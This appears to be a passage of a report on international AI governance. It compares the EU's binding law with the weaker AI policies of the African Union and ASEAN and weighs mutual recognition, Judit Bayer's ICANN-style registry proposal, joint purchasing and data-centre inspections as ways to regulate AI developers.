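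Of the conditions that make EU law binding, the United States and China most clearly lack trusted courts. European judges came to accept the Court of Justice's authority over decades, and not completely. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow its ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not automatically bind American courts. The Communist Party leads China's courts, and the Chinese government rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. EU law is effective because domestic judges enforce it, and a foreign inspector could not rely on such enforcement in either country.

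The EU also grew slowly. Its founders began in 1951 with coal and steel and added a common market six years later. The Court could not fine a disobedient member until 1993. According to *The ‘Van Gend en Loos moment’*, people remember the 1963 judgment more for what it supposedly began than for what it was, since the Court's authority developed through many later cases. If an AI agency took 42 years to gain the power to fine its members, it would be far too late to regulate the models that worry governments now.

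Security concerns also helped bind the six founders, which had recently fought one another but in the 1950s all feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. The United States and China, by contrast, are each other's main military rival. An uncontrolled AI agent could threaten both. Their new incident channel suggests that they recognise this, but the shared fear has so far produced only an exchange of warnings.

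The conditions for binding members are even weaker at the global level. The World Trade Organization comes closest to having a court, but the United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. UN agencies also lack the EU's simplest means of enforcement, withholding subsidies, because they depend on payments from their richest members and pay them few subsidies.

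States that copied the EU's institutions without these conditions have had less success. The Andean Community in South America set up a court modelled on the EU's, which began work in 1984. Andean Community law also has direct effect and primacy, but the great majority of the court's cases concern patents and trademarks, and Venezuela left the Community in 2006.

A more modest arrangement than the EU's may suit rivals better. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. They did this without a supranational court or majority voting. Relations had already improved, and neither country had a bomb to give up, so it was an easier case than AI. But the United States and China could copy this kind of inspection without first building anything like the EU.

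### The African Union and ASEAN

Two other regional organisations have adopted AI policies, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Neither policy is legally binding.

| | European Union | African Union | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 | 55 | 11 |
| Main AI text | AI Act, 2024 | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024 |
| Legal force | Binds states and companies | Recommends action to governments | Voluntary advice, mainly to companies |
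| Penalties | Fines and withdrawal from the market | None | None |
| Funding | EU budget of nearly €200 billion a year for all purposes | No guaranteed budget for the strategy | No dedicated fund |
| Annual output of the region | About $20 trillion | About $3 trillion | About $4 trillion |

The African strategy is mainly a development plan. It calls on governments to write national AI policies, train people, invest in data and computing, and protect people from harm. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced a planned $60 billion AI fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. If donors and investors paid for it, a fund of that size would matter more than any rule in the strategy.

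The African Union can produce binding law, but slowly. Its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, needed 15 ratifications and took effect only in 2023. An AI convention that took nine years would probably be out of date by the time it took effect.

ASEAN's guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, security and accountability, and advises companies on assessing risks and when to keep a person involved in decisions. Its members added advice on generative AI in 2025. ASEAN normally decides by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs, so it could not have outvoted a government as the EU does. These practices also make agreement easier among one-party states, monarchies and democracies. Any member that wants stricter rules has to pass them itself, as Vietnam has done.

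### Regional rules joined by mutual recognition

Under one proposal, regions would keep their own rules and recognise each other's checks. If the EU and ASEAN both required safety evaluations, a developer could take an approved test in Singapore and use the result in Germany. Companies would save money, regulators could share scarce experts, and no government would have to accept a common court.

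Regulators in different jurisdictions can rely on each other's work in some technical fields. American and European regulators now rely on each other's inspections of most medicine factories. They signed their first agreement in 1998 but did not complete the arrangement for human medicines until 2019, after the American regulator had assessed the inspectorate of every EU country.

A region that recognizes another's approvals also accepts its regulator's mistakes. European aviation authorities had relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, they reviewed the aircraft themselves and kept it grounded until January 2021. An AI developer could take its model to whichever region had the easiest test. Regions would therefore need a common minimum standard and a way to audit each other's regulators, which would make the plan similar to the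 proposal by Trager, Harack and colleagues to certify whole countries.

Few governments outside the EU require evaluations of frontier models, so mutual recognition would have little to cover for now. It could spread good tests once more countries require them, but it would not by itself make the United States or China require evaluations. It would also normally apply when a company wants to sell a model, after the training run is over.

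### Bayer's organisation led by the EU

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Judit Bayer develops her 2025 scheme further. Her plan would combine regional rules with a small global organisation. Members would first accept a short list of principles on transparency, harmful uses and minimum safety. Regions such as the EU or ASEAN could then agree on stricter rules among themselves, as long as their systems remained compatible with the global ones.

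Researchers and civil society would be represented alongside states and companies. States could veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement. A rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours of a warning. Few of the other agency designs provide for decisions that quickly.

Bayer takes her enforcement method from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN has power over the companies that run domains because a domain outside the common system is useless to most people. The AI interfaces listed on her proposed register would use a special domain, .aiapi, and operators that broke the principles could lose their registration.

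One weakness of the comparison is that an AI interface works at an ordinary web address, so a company would lose little by staying out of .aiapi unless governments or cloud providers made registration compulsory. Bayer acknowledges that the bottleneck would be legal. Her earlier version left enforcement to member states, so the bottleneck would depend on the same governments that are reluctant to accept a regulator.

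The EU could require registration for models sold in Europe, which would give the organisation some power from the start. Bayer also thinks the EU is neutral enough to bring rivals together. That may be true for many countries, but the American government already accuses the EU of using digital law against American companies. An invitation issued jointly with Singapore, Kenya or Brazil might look less like an attempt to export the AI Act.

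### Regions with few developers and small markets

All these regional plans face the objection that most regions have little to withhold from companies. A region without frontier developers or a rich market can publish the same rules as the EU, but a company may ignore them or leave.

Governments could respond by acting together. In the earlier example, a developer makes €10 million a year in a smaller country. If following that country's safety rules cost €100 million, the developer would leave. If 30 such countries adopted identical rules and the developer had to pay the €100 million only once, it would earn €300 million from the group and keep €200 million by staying. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a common rule can keep a developer from leaving when 30 separate rules would not.

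Joint purchasing could achieve something similar without new legislation. Countries in the Americas have bought vaccines together through the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s. African or Southeast Asian governments could buy AI services for schools, hospitals and tax offices under one contract, which might require the supplier to share safety evaluations and report incidents. The governments would have to keep buying as a group even if a supplier offered one of them a discount to sign separately. Joint purchasing would also influence only the companies that wanted the contract, and a developer might consider it too small to pursue.

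Some countries also have influence because foreign companies build data centres on their territory. The Malaysian state of Johor has become a major site for them, and in July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. A host government can send inspectors into a data centre without permission from Washington or Beijing. But a company that disliked inspections in Johor could build its next data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride away, so a common ASEAN rule would help.
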